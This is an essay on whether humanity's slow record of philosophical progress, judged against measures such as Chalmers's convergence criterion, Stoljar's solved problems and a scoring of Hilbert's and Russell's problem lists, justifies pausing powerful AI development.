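# The track record of human philosophy, and whether it justifies waiting for slow human inquiry before powerful AI

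## The argument from humanity's philosophical record

The track record of human philosophy is how well people have answered questions that they could not settle by experiment or proof, such as what makes an act right or what a mind is. Over some twenty-five centuries of written argument, people have reached agreement on some of these questions and given up moral errors that their ancestors defended, but many of the largest questions remain in dispute. The record has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some writers on AI want humanity to slow the development of powerful systems so that human inquiry can get further first, and they need grounds for thinking that it would.

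Wei Dai, a computer engineer, cites humanity's philosophical record as one of several reasons for an AI pause, meaning a deliberate halt or long slowdown in the development of more capable AI. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, credits Dai with work in cryptography and long-standing contributions to AI safety and to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it works and what makes its reasoning good. In an online comment, Dai wrote that humans have a track record of making philosophical progress, "at least apparently", over the long run. Dai added that people seem better at philosophy, relative to their technical skill, than current AI systems are, and that a pause might leave time for progress in metaphilosophy, or at least for more people to take an interest in it.

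Dai's phrase "at least apparently" leaves open the possibility that people have merely changed their minds, and "over the long run" gives no rate. Dai does not admire the record as a whole, and in the same comment expresses strong worry about human-driven inquiry (philosophical work in which people, not AI systems, produce and judge the arguments) going wrong. When someone asked for historical cases where careful philosophical reasoning, or the lack of it, made the most difference, Dai's examples of harm included social Darwinism and revolutions driven by flawed ideologies. The examples of benefit were the concept of the naturalistic fallacy, roughly the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is natural, and a fairly wide awareness, including among AI researchers, that human values are complex and that moral certainty is out of place. Both benefits are warnings against error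 rather than answers to old questions, so they give only modest support to high hopes for human philosophy.

### Why open questions matter before powerful AI

A society that acts on a mistaken philosophical view can do terrible harm, but until now its descendants have usually been able to act on a different one. Powerful AI may remove that chance. It could let people make choices of enormous scale very quickly, and help a government or company enforce one set of values indefinitely. This is usually called lock-in, meaning that one set of values or institutions becomes practically impossible to change.

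Consciousness is the clearest case. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Dai argues that solving AI welfare, the problem of whether AI systems can fare well or badly and what people would then owe them, may depend on a good understanding of consciousness. Companies can run many copies of one system, so if the copies can suffer, treating them as tools would be wrong on a vast scale. But giving protections and resources to systems that cannot suffer would take something from beings who can. Even if people knew which systems have experiences, they would still need to know which experiences are bad. One commenter under Dai's post proposed that an experience is bad if it includes a preference to be dead. Dai doubted this, because evolution could have given people a desire to live even if their lives contain more bad than good.

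Population size raises a different difficulty. Suppose a civilisation can support either ten billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each on some scale, or a trillion with a wellbeing of 1 each. The totals are 800 billion and 1,000 billion, so anyone who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing must prefer the trillion barely tolerable lives, while anyone who ranks them by average wellbeing must prefer the ten billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the first result the "repugnant conclusion", and philosophers still disagree about how to avoid it or whether to accept it. The choice might become a real one with digital minds, because people could copy them at will.

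The right attitude to risk is just as unsettled. One test case is a bet that doubles the value of the future with a probability of 51 percent and otherwise destroys it. Its expected value is 1.02 times the starting value, so a strict maximiser of expected value accepts it, and accepts every repeat of the bet on the winnings. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22 percent, while the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. Many people find that policy mad, but it is hard to state a precise rule that forbids it without producing odd results elsewhere. Whoever first controls the energy and matter of other star systems would face the questions of population and risk together, and an early division of those resources might bind everyone who came later.

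Building AI directly involves some of this philosophy. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* is the ninth essay in Joe Carlsmith's series on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In it, he discusses a common view in the alignment debate that the problem is partly philosophical, and perhaps especially ethical. Dai expects the transition to advanced AI to happen while most of the relevant problems are still wide open or thoroughly confused, and calls this an additional reason to pause or stop AI development.

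In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same situation as philosophy with a deadline. He reasoned that minds more capable than ours could probably take over most of the old questions, so present thinkers should postpone those and work on the few that people need answered before such minds arrive. Dai wants to push back the deadline instead. Bostrom has since moved further from Dai's position. According to *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), an article in the magazine Mindplex, a new working paper by Bostrom makes a mathematical case for cautious acceleration towards superintelligence.

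### Three terms and the disputes inside them

From here on, a philosophical question means one that no agreed method of experiment or proof yet settles. Questions about the motion of the planets belonged to philosophy until astronomers and physicists found ways to test the answers, so a count of what remains in philosophy today will miss some of its successes. This makes it harder to interpret the thesis of David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, that philosophers have converged little on the big questions of their field.

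Dai uses "metaphilosophy" in a more ambitious sense than the standard one, to mean an attempt to understand all philosophical reasoning in some unified way, including the reasoning of metaphilosophers. One commenter on Dai's post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called the concept "so hopelessly broad" that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. This objection has some force against a research programme, but Dai's practical worry is narrower. Dai worries that human judgement is the only way to assess progress on philosophical problems, and that a clever arguer may find it easier to fool that judgement than to make progress.

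Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it is correct, moral progress means getting closer to those truths. If it is false, two societies could reason without mistakes and still end up with different values, and "progress" would have to mean something weaker, such as fewer factual errors and contradictions. One participant in the discussion under Dai's posts argued that there is no correct system of ethics and that people should get their own values. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment, replied that the same scepticism would let someone deny that two and two make four. The sceptic answered that people who disagree about a falling rock can nearly always reach agreement, or at least find the source of the disagreement, but people who disagree about right and wrong often cannot.

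That answer turns a dispute about the nature of morality into one about history: how far people have come to agree on moral questions, and whether argument led them to agree. Agreement would not prove realism, since people can share a mistake or a temperament, and lasting disagreement would not refute it. But anyone who thinks that inquiry left to itself will arrive at moral truth ought to be able to point to cases where it seems to have done so.

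### From past progress to a pause

Dai states the point about the record in a single line and does not spell out how it leads to a pause. Filled in, the reasoning needs six premises:

1. Progress has occurred: people have answered some philosophical questions correctly, or at least moved towards correct answers.
2. The process that produced this progress would continue during a pause.
3. Enough further progress would come in the time available.
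4. People, including those with power, would recognise the results and act on them.
5. No irreversible error would come first.
6. No better alternative exists, such as handing the questions to AI systems that reason about them more reliably than people do.

Philosophy's past success is evidence about its future only to the extent that the causes of that success persist, and nobody is sure what they were. Universities and journals would survive a pause. But if older progress owed as much to new sciences, or to contact between societies that lived differently, the effect of a pause would depend on what else it stopped. Kosoy thinks that academic philosophy lacked the right tools and that theoretical computer science, especially the theory of AI, now makes its problems tractable. On that view, philosophy's past pace is a poor guide to its future pace, and a pause should stop the building of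 AI systems but let theoretical work continue. The moral sceptic in the same discussion replied that such formal versions of the problems leave out everything that made people care about them.

Dai's use of the record is weakest on timing. Dai writes that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which may take at least multiple decades, judging from comparable fields such as metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true) and the philosophy of mathematics. Dai therefore calls for a long pause. But the slow progress that makes a long pause necessary also makes success during it less likely. One commenter observed that a pause of decades may do little for problems that people have been trying to solve for centuries. Another expected any achievable pause to be only a "speed bump", and so thought the plan not worth much effort.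 These remarks show that long-run human progress can't justify a pause without an estimate of how fast that progress is, though they don't show that a pause would be useless.

How much philosophical progress is enough depends on what the progress is for. A participant in the same thread pointed out that some problems have deadlines, meaning that a particular piece of progress must exist by the time a particular situation arrives. This differs both from having to solve a whole field and from having no need to solve anything. To refrain from creating a trillion minds of unknown status, a civilisation may not need a finished theory of consciousness, only the recognition that it doesn't know their status and the will to hold back. This requires less philosophical progress but more self-restraint, which has to be achieved politically.

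A correct philosophical answer also has to be accepted before it can change anything. Dai thinks a good future may require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. The obstacle, in Dai's view, is that morality is largely a status game, which people seldom admit because admitting it would lower their status. If so, arguments can spread because of who holds them, and a view's growing popularity is weak evidence that it is true. This also weakens Dai's own reading of the record, since some of the apparent progress might be a change in what earns respect.

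The argument also needs all six premises to hold. If each has a probability of 80 percent, conditional on the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold is about 26 percent. A 26 percent chance of a good outcome would still favour waiting if the alternative offered 10 percent, and a pause that brought half the hoped-for progress could be worth having. Dai's case for a pause also does not rest on the record alone. Someone could reject every premise about philosophy and still support a pause because nobody yet knows how to keep powerful AI under control.

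### What it would mean to trust human inquiry

People who say they trust or distrust human inquiry may have any of three claims in mind: that it eventually finds the right answers, that it finds them in time, or that it avoids disaster along the way. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A society could be certain to reach the truth in ten thousand years, which wouldn't help anyone who must decide within thirty. It could also avoid disaster for centuries by keeping its options open, yet learn nothing about ethics.

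Suppose, for illustration, that inquiry has a 5 percent chance of settling some question in each decade. It will almost surely succeed eventually, but the chance of success is only about 14 percent within thirty years and about 79 percent within three hundred. Now suppose that each decade also carries a 2 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Over three hundred years, the chance of catastrophe is about 45 percent. Waiting longer therefore makes both an answer and a catastrophe more likely. This is also the difficulty with proposals for a long reflection, a period of perhaps centuries in which a secure humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Such proposals assume that humanity is already safe from catastrophe.

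Dai's sentence is about eventual success. The case for a pause of a few decades depends on timely success, or on enough restraint to prevent disaster while the questions stay open. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

Judging the record therefore starts with deciding what counts as progress and choosing the questions to score before looking at how they turned out, because a list of known successes would make any field look good. The next step is to examine cases from logic, mathematics and the theory of knowledge, noting how long each took, and then moral cases, above all slavery, giving philosophers' failures as much weight as their insights. Surveys of living philosophers measure how much they agree now and how fast that is changing. Together, the dated cases and the surveys allow a rough estimate of what another fifty or several hundred years might bring.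 That estimate has to be weighed against the ways a long wait could fail and against what AI systems might do with the same questions.

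## Deciding what counts as progress and which questions to score

Philosophers disagree about whether their field has advanced largely because they count different things as progress. Those who count only old questions that now have an agreed answer find little, while those who also count refuted theories and useful distinctions find a great deal. The choice of questions matters as much as the measure, because scoring only current controversies understates progress as badly as scoring only known successes overstates it.

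### Convergence to the truth

Much of the recent debate starts from David Chalmers's proposal to measure progress by agreement on true answers. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers thinks it obvious that philosophy makes some progress, and asks why it doesn't make more. His central thesis is that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy. A field's big questions at a given time are the ones its members would list as big at that time. In philosophy, these include how the mind relates to the body, whether there is a god, and what the basic principles of morality are. Convergence on an answer is the increase in agreement on it over a stated period. It is large if it matches the convergence in the hard sciences, in which he includes mathematics, on their own big questions over the same period.

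Chalmers would measure progress on the questions that were big at the start of the period. Today's big questions would be a poor test, since questions are big largely because philosophers disagree about them.

Chalmers's argument has two premises. The empirical premise is that there has been no large collective convergence on philosophy's big questions. The bridging premise is that if there has been no large convergence, there has been no large convergence to the truth. This second premise isn't purely logical, because "large" is relative to convergence in science. If scientists had converged strongly on falsehoods and philosophers weakly on truths, philosophers would have converged less than scientists, but more of their convergence would be on the truth. Chalmers finds this far-fetched, because scientists' agreement is at least as likely as philosophers' to be on the truth.

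Chalmers's argument depends mostly on its empirical premise, and he admits that nobody has the data to establish it. He would like surveys of philosophers and scientists from 1809, 1909 and so on, in which each generation named its big questions and answered those of its predecessors. Instead he has a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, in which only one of thirty questions drew more than 80 percent to a single answer, and a comparison of two old lists of problems, one mathematical and one philosophical. A survey from a single year can't show whether agreement has risen.

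Chalmers grants that his thesis allows for several kinds of progress, which he identifies by dropping its words one at a time. Without "large", he sees a major movement towards atheism and a minor one towards physicalism, the view that the mind is physical. If those movements are towards the truth, he allows, perhaps 10 to 20 percent more philosophers held true beliefs in 2009 than in 1809 about the big questions of 1809. A theist would call part of that change regress. Without "collective", some individuals or schools may have reached the truth but failed to convince the others. Without "big", the record improves sharply, because philosophers have agreed on many smaller results, most of which rule out a particular theory. And if progress need not mean convergence to the truth, he counts better arguments, new methods and a deeper understanding of why the questions are hard.

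In his view, collective knowledge is missing. A few philosophers may know the answer to a question, but a community in serious disagreement about it does not. Herman Cappelen, another philosopher, rejects this. He compares the search for philosophical truth to a search for a gold coin in a haystack, where if one of us finds the coin, we have found it. The comparison works only if everyone can recognise gold. In philosophy, the person with the right answer has colleagues who each defend a different one, and an outsider who needs to act on an answer can't tell which to choose.

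### Problems solved, and understanding gained

In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Daniel Stoljar defends "reasonable optimism", the view that philosophers have solved reasonably many of their problems, so people should expect them to solve reasonably many more. He argues that philosophical problems often consist of three claims that can't all be true. The first sets a limit on what can be true, or on what people can know or reasonably believe. The second is that some particular thing would lie beyond that limit, and the third is that the thing exists anyway. Stoljar calls this a boundary problem, and solving it means giving up or amending one of the claims.

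Stoljar's main example is the mind–body problem as René Descartes posed it in the seventeenth century. Descartes identified matter with extension, or taking up space. In this case the three claims are that every truth is a truth about extension or depends on such truths, that truths about thought do not, and that there are truths about thought. Descartes rejected the first and concluded that thought is something over and above matter. After his death, philosophers and scientists came to hold that matter fills space and is not the same as space. This removed the clear idea of matter that Descartes's proof relied on, and Stoljar counts the problem as solved. He also counts David Hume's problem of induction as solved, because hardly anyone now assumes that a reasonable inference has to follow by logic.

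Stoljar answers the complaint that these results are merely negative by arguing that the three claims in a paradox are inconsistent, so anyone who resolves it has to reject at least one. He is right, but some rejections teach more than others. Learning that one proof of the soul fails is a gain, but it barely helps someone who wants to know which beings can think.

Dellsén, Lawler and Norton complain in *Thinking about Progress* that optimists and pessimists talk past each other because they rarely say what progress is. They borrow four possible accounts of progress from the philosophy of science: accepting theories that come closer to the whole truth, reducing the number or importance of unsolved problems, gaining knowledge, and gaining understanding. On the original problem-solving account, each research tradition decides what counts as a problem, which oddly implies that a community can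 make progress by losing interest in a question it hasn't answered.

If progress means getting closer to the truth, philosophers can make progress while agreeing less. Suppose every philosopher accepts a theory that captures half of the truth, and then a fifth of them switch to one that captures 80 percent. The average share of the truth captured by their theories rises from 50 to 56 percent, but the chance that two randomly chosen philosophers accept the same theory falls from 100 to 68 percent. Chalmers would have to score this as divergence, although some philosophers now accept a better theory.

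Later, Dellsén and the same two colleagues, joined by Tina Firing, argued in *What Is Philosophical Progress?* that philosophy progresses when research puts people in a position to understand something better, which means to represent more accurately or more fully what it depends on and what depends on it. Publishing a good argument can be enough, even if nobody is convinced. But they concede that outsiders are hardly in a position to understand when experts divide fairly evenly among popular views and the outsiders have no realistic way to judge between them, which matters a good deal for anyone deciding whether to rely on philosophers.

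Eric Dietrich takes the extreme position in his 2011 paper "There Is No Progress in Philosophy". He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where the physics lectures would baffle him but he could join in the ethics class, and the professor might even agree with him. Dietrich has a fair point about topics, but this is a weak test of progress because a field can keep its topics while discarding many of its answers. Aristotle would also need some teaching before he could follow a modern logic class.

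These measures score Descartes's case very differently. Stoljar counts it as a solved problem. Dellsén and colleagues would count it as progress, though normally less than a positive account of the mind would bring. Chalmers would see progress on a smaller question but none on the big question of how mind relates to body, since philosophers still disagree about it. Dietrich would presumably point out that they are still arguing about dualism.

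### Should philosophers agree at all?

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right ideal. Helton's draft *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* (2022) describes two imaginary communities of philosophers, each as large and long-lived as one likes. In one, nearly everybody agrees on the central questions and disputes only details. In the other, no consensus outlasts a generation. Helton finds it obvious that the agreeing community falls short of the ideal, because it looks so much like a religious body organised around a doctrine. She doubts that this reaction is mere attachment to the familiar, since scientists before aviation longed for flight, which was unfamiliar to them. She concludes that either agreement is a symptom of something wrong in a philosophical community, or present methods are so crude that no amount of work with them could produce philosophical knowledge.

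Helton grants that not everyone shares her intuition, and she doesn't say why the people she describes agree. Mathematicians agree that there are infinitely many primes, and nobody suspects them of dogma. Still, either half of her dilemma would count against waiting for answers. If good philosophers never converge, a long pause won't lead them to an agreed answer. If the methods are hopeless, more years of using them won't help.

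The philosopher Helen Beebee does not measure philosophical progress by truth. As Dellsén and colleagues report her view, philosophers make progress by finding coherent sets of positions that survive examination, and judging whether one set is better than another is not part of their task. This may be a good aim for a seminar, but a government that had to choose a policy would get several coherent positions and no advice on which to pick.

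Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, accepts that truth matters but doubts that agreement is a sign of it. She starts from the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but if each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is wrong just as often.

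Smith thinks philosophers are independent enough, because they read one another but seldom just follow a leader, but she doubts their competence. Psychologists have found that people seek out and weigh evidence in ways that favour what they already believe, and that intelligence does not prevent this. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same pair of fictitious studies, and each side was more convinced by the study that supported its view. A philosopher with a strong prior conviction will therefore tend to end up right only if she began right. The risk of this bias is greatest on questions people have convictions about before studying them, such as how to live, whether there is a god and what governments should do. It is smaller on abstract technical questions, though early training influences philosophers' views even there. The philosopher G. A. Cohen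 noticed that his contemporaries at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those at Harvard mostly did not.

This is a strong argument against judging whether a view is true by how many people hold it. It is a weaker argument against treating changes of mind as evidence. If bias pushes people back towards their starting point, then movement away from it needs some other explanation. Good reasons are one candidate, and another is that a department hired people who already held the newer view. A rise in agreement is therefore better evidence than agreement at a single date, provided that someone checks how the rise came about.

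Someone deciding whether to wait for human inquiry needs answers to the questions their decision depends on, and outsiders must be able to recognise them as answers. Understanding that stays within a divided profession doesn't meet that need, even if it is real. Convergence is the measure that comes closest, but negative answers should also count, since a decision may only require knowing that some theory is false. Agreement should earn full credit only where argument or evidence seems to have produced it. Here, a question is settled when nearly all who study it accept a single answer, positive or negative, and objections no longer reopen the debate. This standard will miss truths that only a minority has seen, and it can count a shared mistake as progress.

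### A number for agreement

Suppose a share *p* of philosophers answers yes to a question and the rest answer no. Two philosophers picked at random agree if both say yes, which has probability *p* × *p*, or if both say no, which has probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*).

| Split | Both say yes | Both say no | Chance that the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70/30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
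| 95/5 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.905 |

With a 70/30 majority, the chance that two randomly chosen members of a community agree is 0.58, only eight points above that of an even split. This pairwise measure rises faster as the majority nears unanimity. That fits a suggestion Chalmers makes in a footnote to the preprint of his paper, that a shift from 79 to 99 percent support should count as more convergence than a shift from 40 to 60. The first shift raises the chance of agreement from 0.67 to 0.98, while the second leaves it at 0.52 because the majority has merely changed sides. The pairwise figure should therefore be reported with the raw shares, since on its own it can hide a complete reversal of opinion.

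Chalmers mentions a more elaborate statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. It equals 1 − *D*o/*D*e, where *D*o is the observed disagreement and *D*e is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers normally estimate *D*e by pooling the answers to all the questions and calculating how often two answers from the pool would differ.

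Alpha therefore needs several questions. With only one, the pool contains only the answers to that question, so the observed and expected disagreement are equal, and alpha is 0 whether the split is 50/50 or 95/5. If there are two questions, and 95 percent say yes to one and 95 percent say no to the other, disagreement within each question is 0.095. The pool is half yes and half no, so the expected disagreement is 0.5, and alpha is 1 − 0.095/0.5 = 0.81.

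Even then the result depends on wording. If a survey rephrased the question that drew 95 percent noes so that the same people answered yes, the pool would become 95 percent yes, the expected disagreement would drop to 0.095, and alpha would fall to 0, although nobody had changed their mind. The statistic suits tasks in which every question has the same set of answers, as when several readers sort many newspaper articles into the same few categories. "Yes" to free will and "yes" to God have nothing in common that would justify pooling them. Chalmers leaves the choice of measure open and says that his purpose needs a variant of alpha. For a single yes-or-no question, the simplest variant treats an even split as the level of agreement expected by chance, which gives the three splits in the table scores of 0, 0.16 and 0.81.

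### Choosing questions before knowing the answers

Suppose a field began a century with 100 big questions, settled 40 of them, and raised 60 new ones that are all still open. A historian who asks about the field's triumphs will find 40 questions, all settled. A pollster who asks what researchers now argue about will collect 120 questions, none settled. Only someone who kept the original list will get the right figure, 40 out of 100. The historian and the pollster have both made the mistake of hindsight selection, because the outcomes of the questions determined which ones they looked at.

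Both errors occur in the debate. Stoljar cites problems from Descartes and Hume that he thinks philosophers have solved. These are central cases, and they refute the claim that no such cases exist, but two successes can't establish a rate. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton describe a position they call net pessimism, on which losses in some areas of philosophy cancel gains in others. No set of examples, however good, can refute that position.

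The 2009 survey errs in the opposite direction because it covered questions that philosophers were still debating. Chalmers rightly points out that several of them, such as free will, God and the basis of ethics, were also big questions in the past, but they are the ones that remained unsettled. A big question of 1809 that philosophers had settled by 1900 had little chance of being included.

Spin-off disciplines, which began as part of philosophy and later left it, complicate the count further. Bertrand Russell remarked in 1912 that once people can have definite knowledge of a subject, they stop calling it philosophy, and he gave astronomy and psychology as examples. Chalmers avoids this problem by measuring progress from 1809 or 1909, after physics had left. Psychology, economics and linguistics left later, but he thinks the questions they resolved were a small part of philosophy's agenda.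 The new fields also did not always answer the questions that had prompted them, and psychologists, for example, have not settled how mind relates to body.

Trust in human inquiry should depend on whether people found the answers, not on which university department they worked in. The sensible rule is therefore to fix a list of questions at some date and count every one that people have settled since. Successes counted this way raise hopes for questions that measurement or proof may one day settle, but do much less for a question such as how much one person's suffering should weigh against another's pleasure.

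It can also be hard to tell whether philosophers are still asking the same question. Philosophers today argue about whether physics leaves room for consciousness. Stoljar calls this a successor problem, distinct from the one Descartes posed, because nobody now identifies matter with extension. He thinks philosophers return to the same topics but ask new questions about them. Historians likewise still study the fall of Rome but ask different questions about it than their predecessors did, and nobody infers that the study of history makes no progress.

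In *Is there progress in philosophy?* (2018), a reply to Stoljar's similarly titled chapter, Slezak argues that some controversies about the mind, in cognitive science as well as philosophy, have remained essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. Slezak objects that Stoljar's caveats and avoidance of historical evidence let him overlook these controversies.

One way to decide between Stoljar and Slezak is to ask what would have satisfied the people who first raised the question. Thomas Hobbes, Antoine Arnauld and Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia all pressed objections on Descartes. Had someone told them that matter is not extension, they would have learned that his proof fails, but not whether a material thing can think, which was the point in dispute. So Stoljar is right that people have disposed of an argument, and Slezak is right that the controversy goes on. A strict score should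 credit only an answer to the original question, while a lenient one can give some credit for clearing away a bad answer or a false premise.

### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

Two famous lists come close to meeting the requirement that questions be chosen in advance. In 1900 David Hilbert presented 23 mathematical problems for the new century, and in 1912 Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, a short introduction for general readers. Chalmers compared the two, crediting the idea to Jeremy Goodman. By his count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, leaving six. None of Russell's problems had led to universal agreement, and almost none had come near it.

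The count for Hilbert's problems has changed since Chalmers made his. The eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with the company's AI system Claude in November 2026. The problem also covers other questions about prime numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture, so the proof at least partly solves it. Mathematicians have also published partial results on the sixth and twelfth problems since 2014, but Chalmers does not list the problems in each category, so his seven partly solved problems may already include those two. A cautious count for December 2026 is therefore ten solved, eight partly solved and five left. Many mathematicians doubt that any result could fully solve the fourth or the last of the 23, because both are so loosely worded. The 2014 count is still the better measure of human-driven inquiry.

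Russell did not number his problems, but his chapters yield thirteen questions. Under the strict rule in the table below, a question gets credit only if it meets the definition of a settled question. Under the lenient rule, it gets credit if at least one answer or premise was a live option in 1912 and no more than about one in ten of those who study the question still hold or rely on it.

| Russell's question (chapter) | Strict | Lenient | State of the debate |
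|---|---|---|---|
| Do people perceive objects, or only "sense-data" in their own minds? (1) | no | yes | Few still defend sense-data; several rival theories remain |
| Does matter exist apart from minds? (2, 4) | no | yes | Few still defend idealism; how anyone knows it is false remains in dispute |
| What is matter like in itself? (3) | no | no | Physicists have dropped the ether but describe only matter's structure and behaviour |
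| How can people think about things they have never experienced? (5) | no | no | Theories of names and descriptions still compete |
| What justifies inference from past to future? (6) | no | yes | Few think that good inference must be deductive |
| Is any knowledge independent of experience? (7) | no | no | Most say yes; a sizeable minority says no |
| How is such knowledge possible? (8) | no | no | No agreed explanation |
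| Do universals, such as whiteness, exist? (9) | no | no | Opinion divides almost evenly |
| How do people know about universals? (10) | no | no | Depends on the previous question |
| Are some beliefs self-evident, and how far should people trust them? (11) | no | no | Open |
| What makes a belief true? (12) | no | yes | Few still define truth as coherence among beliefs |
| What separates knowledge from error and probable opinion? (13) | no | yes | Nearly all agree that truth and justification are not enough |
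| Can pure reasoning prove truths about the universe as a whole? (14) | no | yes | Few defend G. W. F. Hegel's attempt, which Russell attacked |

Under the strict rule, Russell's list scores 0 out of 13 and Hilbert's scores 10 out of 23. Under the lenient rule, Russell's scores 6 out of 13 (46 percent) and Hilbert's scores 18 out of 23 (78 percent). Scoring individual entries takes judgement. The existence of matter comes closest to counting under the strict rule, since 82 percent of philosophers in the 2009 survey accepted that there is a world outside the mind that people can know about. A more generous scorer could also add a point for knowledge independent of experience, since few philosophers still accept John Stuart Mill's theory that arithmetic is a generalisation from observation. But only a much looser definition would raise the strict score far above zero. One of the answers that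 philosophers have abandoned is Russell's own belief in sense-data.

The comparison favors mathematics. Hilbert's fame drew able people to his problems for a century, whereas Russell was describing old disputes to beginners. The lenient columns also don't measure quite the same thing. A partial solution in mathematics is usually a proof of special cases or of one reading of the problem, while a question on Russell's list gets a point whenever a rival answer is ruled out. Most important, nearly all of Hilbert's problems had an agreed standard of success, which was proof. Even a negative result can meet that standard. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a procedure for deciding whether certain equations have whole-number solutions, and the accepted solution is a proof that no such procedure exists. Philosophical questions, by definition, lack such a standard. The gap between 10 and 0 is therefore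 partly a result of how people sort questions into the two fields, and it would be unfair to read it as a difference in skill. The zero is still the relevant number for forecasting answers to philosophical questions.

Russell's thirteen questions are poor evidence about ethics. He explained in his preface that he had kept mainly to problems on which he thought he could say something positive, and had therefore given more room to the theory of knowledge than to metaphysics. He gave no chapter to free will or to the principles of morality. In the last chapter he named a few larger questions, including whether good and evil matter to the universe or only to human beings, but he thought people could not answer them unless their intellectual powers became quite different. In ethics, philosophers have sometimes converged along with the society around them, as Chalmers notes of the belief that all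 people are equal.

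## Settled questions in logic, mathematics and knowledge, and how long each took

Russell's list scores zero under the strict rule partly because it leaves out questions that people had settled before 1912 and others, which he did not ask, that they settled later. Most of the five cases below belong to one of these groups. They were chosen because they are successes, so they can't show how often inquiry succeeds, but they do show what it took to end an argument and how long people waited.

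### Zeno's race

Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher born around 490 BCE, argued that a fast runner can never catch a slow one who has a head start. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno’s Paradoxes*, Achilles runs at 1 metre per second, and a tortoise that crawls at 0.1 metres per second starts 0.9 metres ahead. By the time Achilles has run the 0.9 metres, the tortoise is 0.09 metres ahead. By the time he has run that, it is 0.009 metres ahead, and so on without end. Achilles has infinitely many gaps to close, and Zeno concluded that he never closes them all.

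Diogenes the Cynic reportedly answered Zeno's arguments against motion by standing up and walking. But Zeno held that appearances deceive, and anyone who rejects his conclusion still has to say which step of the argument is wrong. Aristotle tried to in the fourth century BCE. He noted that time divides just as distance does, so shorter stretches take less time. He also saw that this was not enough, because the time then consists of infinitely many pieces as well. His full answer distinguished an actual infinity, whose members all exist together, from a potential one, which is a division that one can always carry further. In his view, Achilles runs a single continuous stretch that nobody has really cut into infinitely many parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes*, this answer satisfied nearly all scholars for 1,500 years.

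The answer that replaced it depends on an exact definition of infinite sums, which the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy supplied in the 1820s. An infinite sum has the value *S* if its running totals get as close to *S* as we like and stay that close. Achilles's running totals are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so after *n* stages he has run 1 − 0.1ⁿ metres. The remaining distance, 0.1ⁿ, eventually drops below any positive number, so the sum is exactly 1 metre, which he runs in 1 second.

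Infinite sums needed a definition because intuition about them is unreliable. In the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, pairing the terms from the start seems to give 0, while setting the first term aside and pairing the rest seems to give 1. Under Cauchy's definition the sum has no value, because its running totals alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Without such a definition, Zeno's critics could say only that Achilles's sum might be finite.

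It still seemed odd that Achilles passes through the endless sequence of points 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, and then through one more, the 1-metre point where he draws level. The whole numbers have the same pattern when written in the order 2, 3, 4, …, 1. Late in the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor developed a theory of infinite collections in which such an order is as legitimate as a finite list. In 1872, Richard Dedekind defined the real numbers in a way that fills the gaps fractions leave in a line.

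Isaac Newton and G. W. Leibniz had invented calculus, the mathematics of continuous change, about two hundred years earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons for the delay. Calculus had to prove useful in physics, and philosophers had to give up the idea that every term in a theory needs a counterpart in experience, since nobody experiences a completed infinity. The early calculus was also unsound. Its inventors used "infinitely small" quantities, which they treated as zero in one line of a calculation and as more than zero in the next. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley rightly criticized these as "ghosts of departed quantities". Cauchy's limits later made them unnecessary.

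Philosophers still argue about supertasks, which are tasks with infinitely many steps completed in a finite time. In 1954 J. F. Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on after a minute, off after another half-minute, on after another quarter, and so on, and asked whether it would be on or off after two minutes. Each time the lamp is switched on it is later switched off, and each time it is switched off it is later switched on, so Thomson concluded that nobody could complete such a task. Paul Benacerraf replied that the story fixes the lamp's state at every moment before two minutes but not at two minutes itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) recounts, John Earman and John Norton later described a physical version, in which a ball bounces on a metal plate, each bounce lasting half as long as the one before, until it comes to rest. If contact with the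 plate closes a circuit, the lamp ends up on, and if contact breaks the circuit, it ends up off. The lamp's final state therefore depends on a detail missing from Thomson's story, and the story contains no contradiction.

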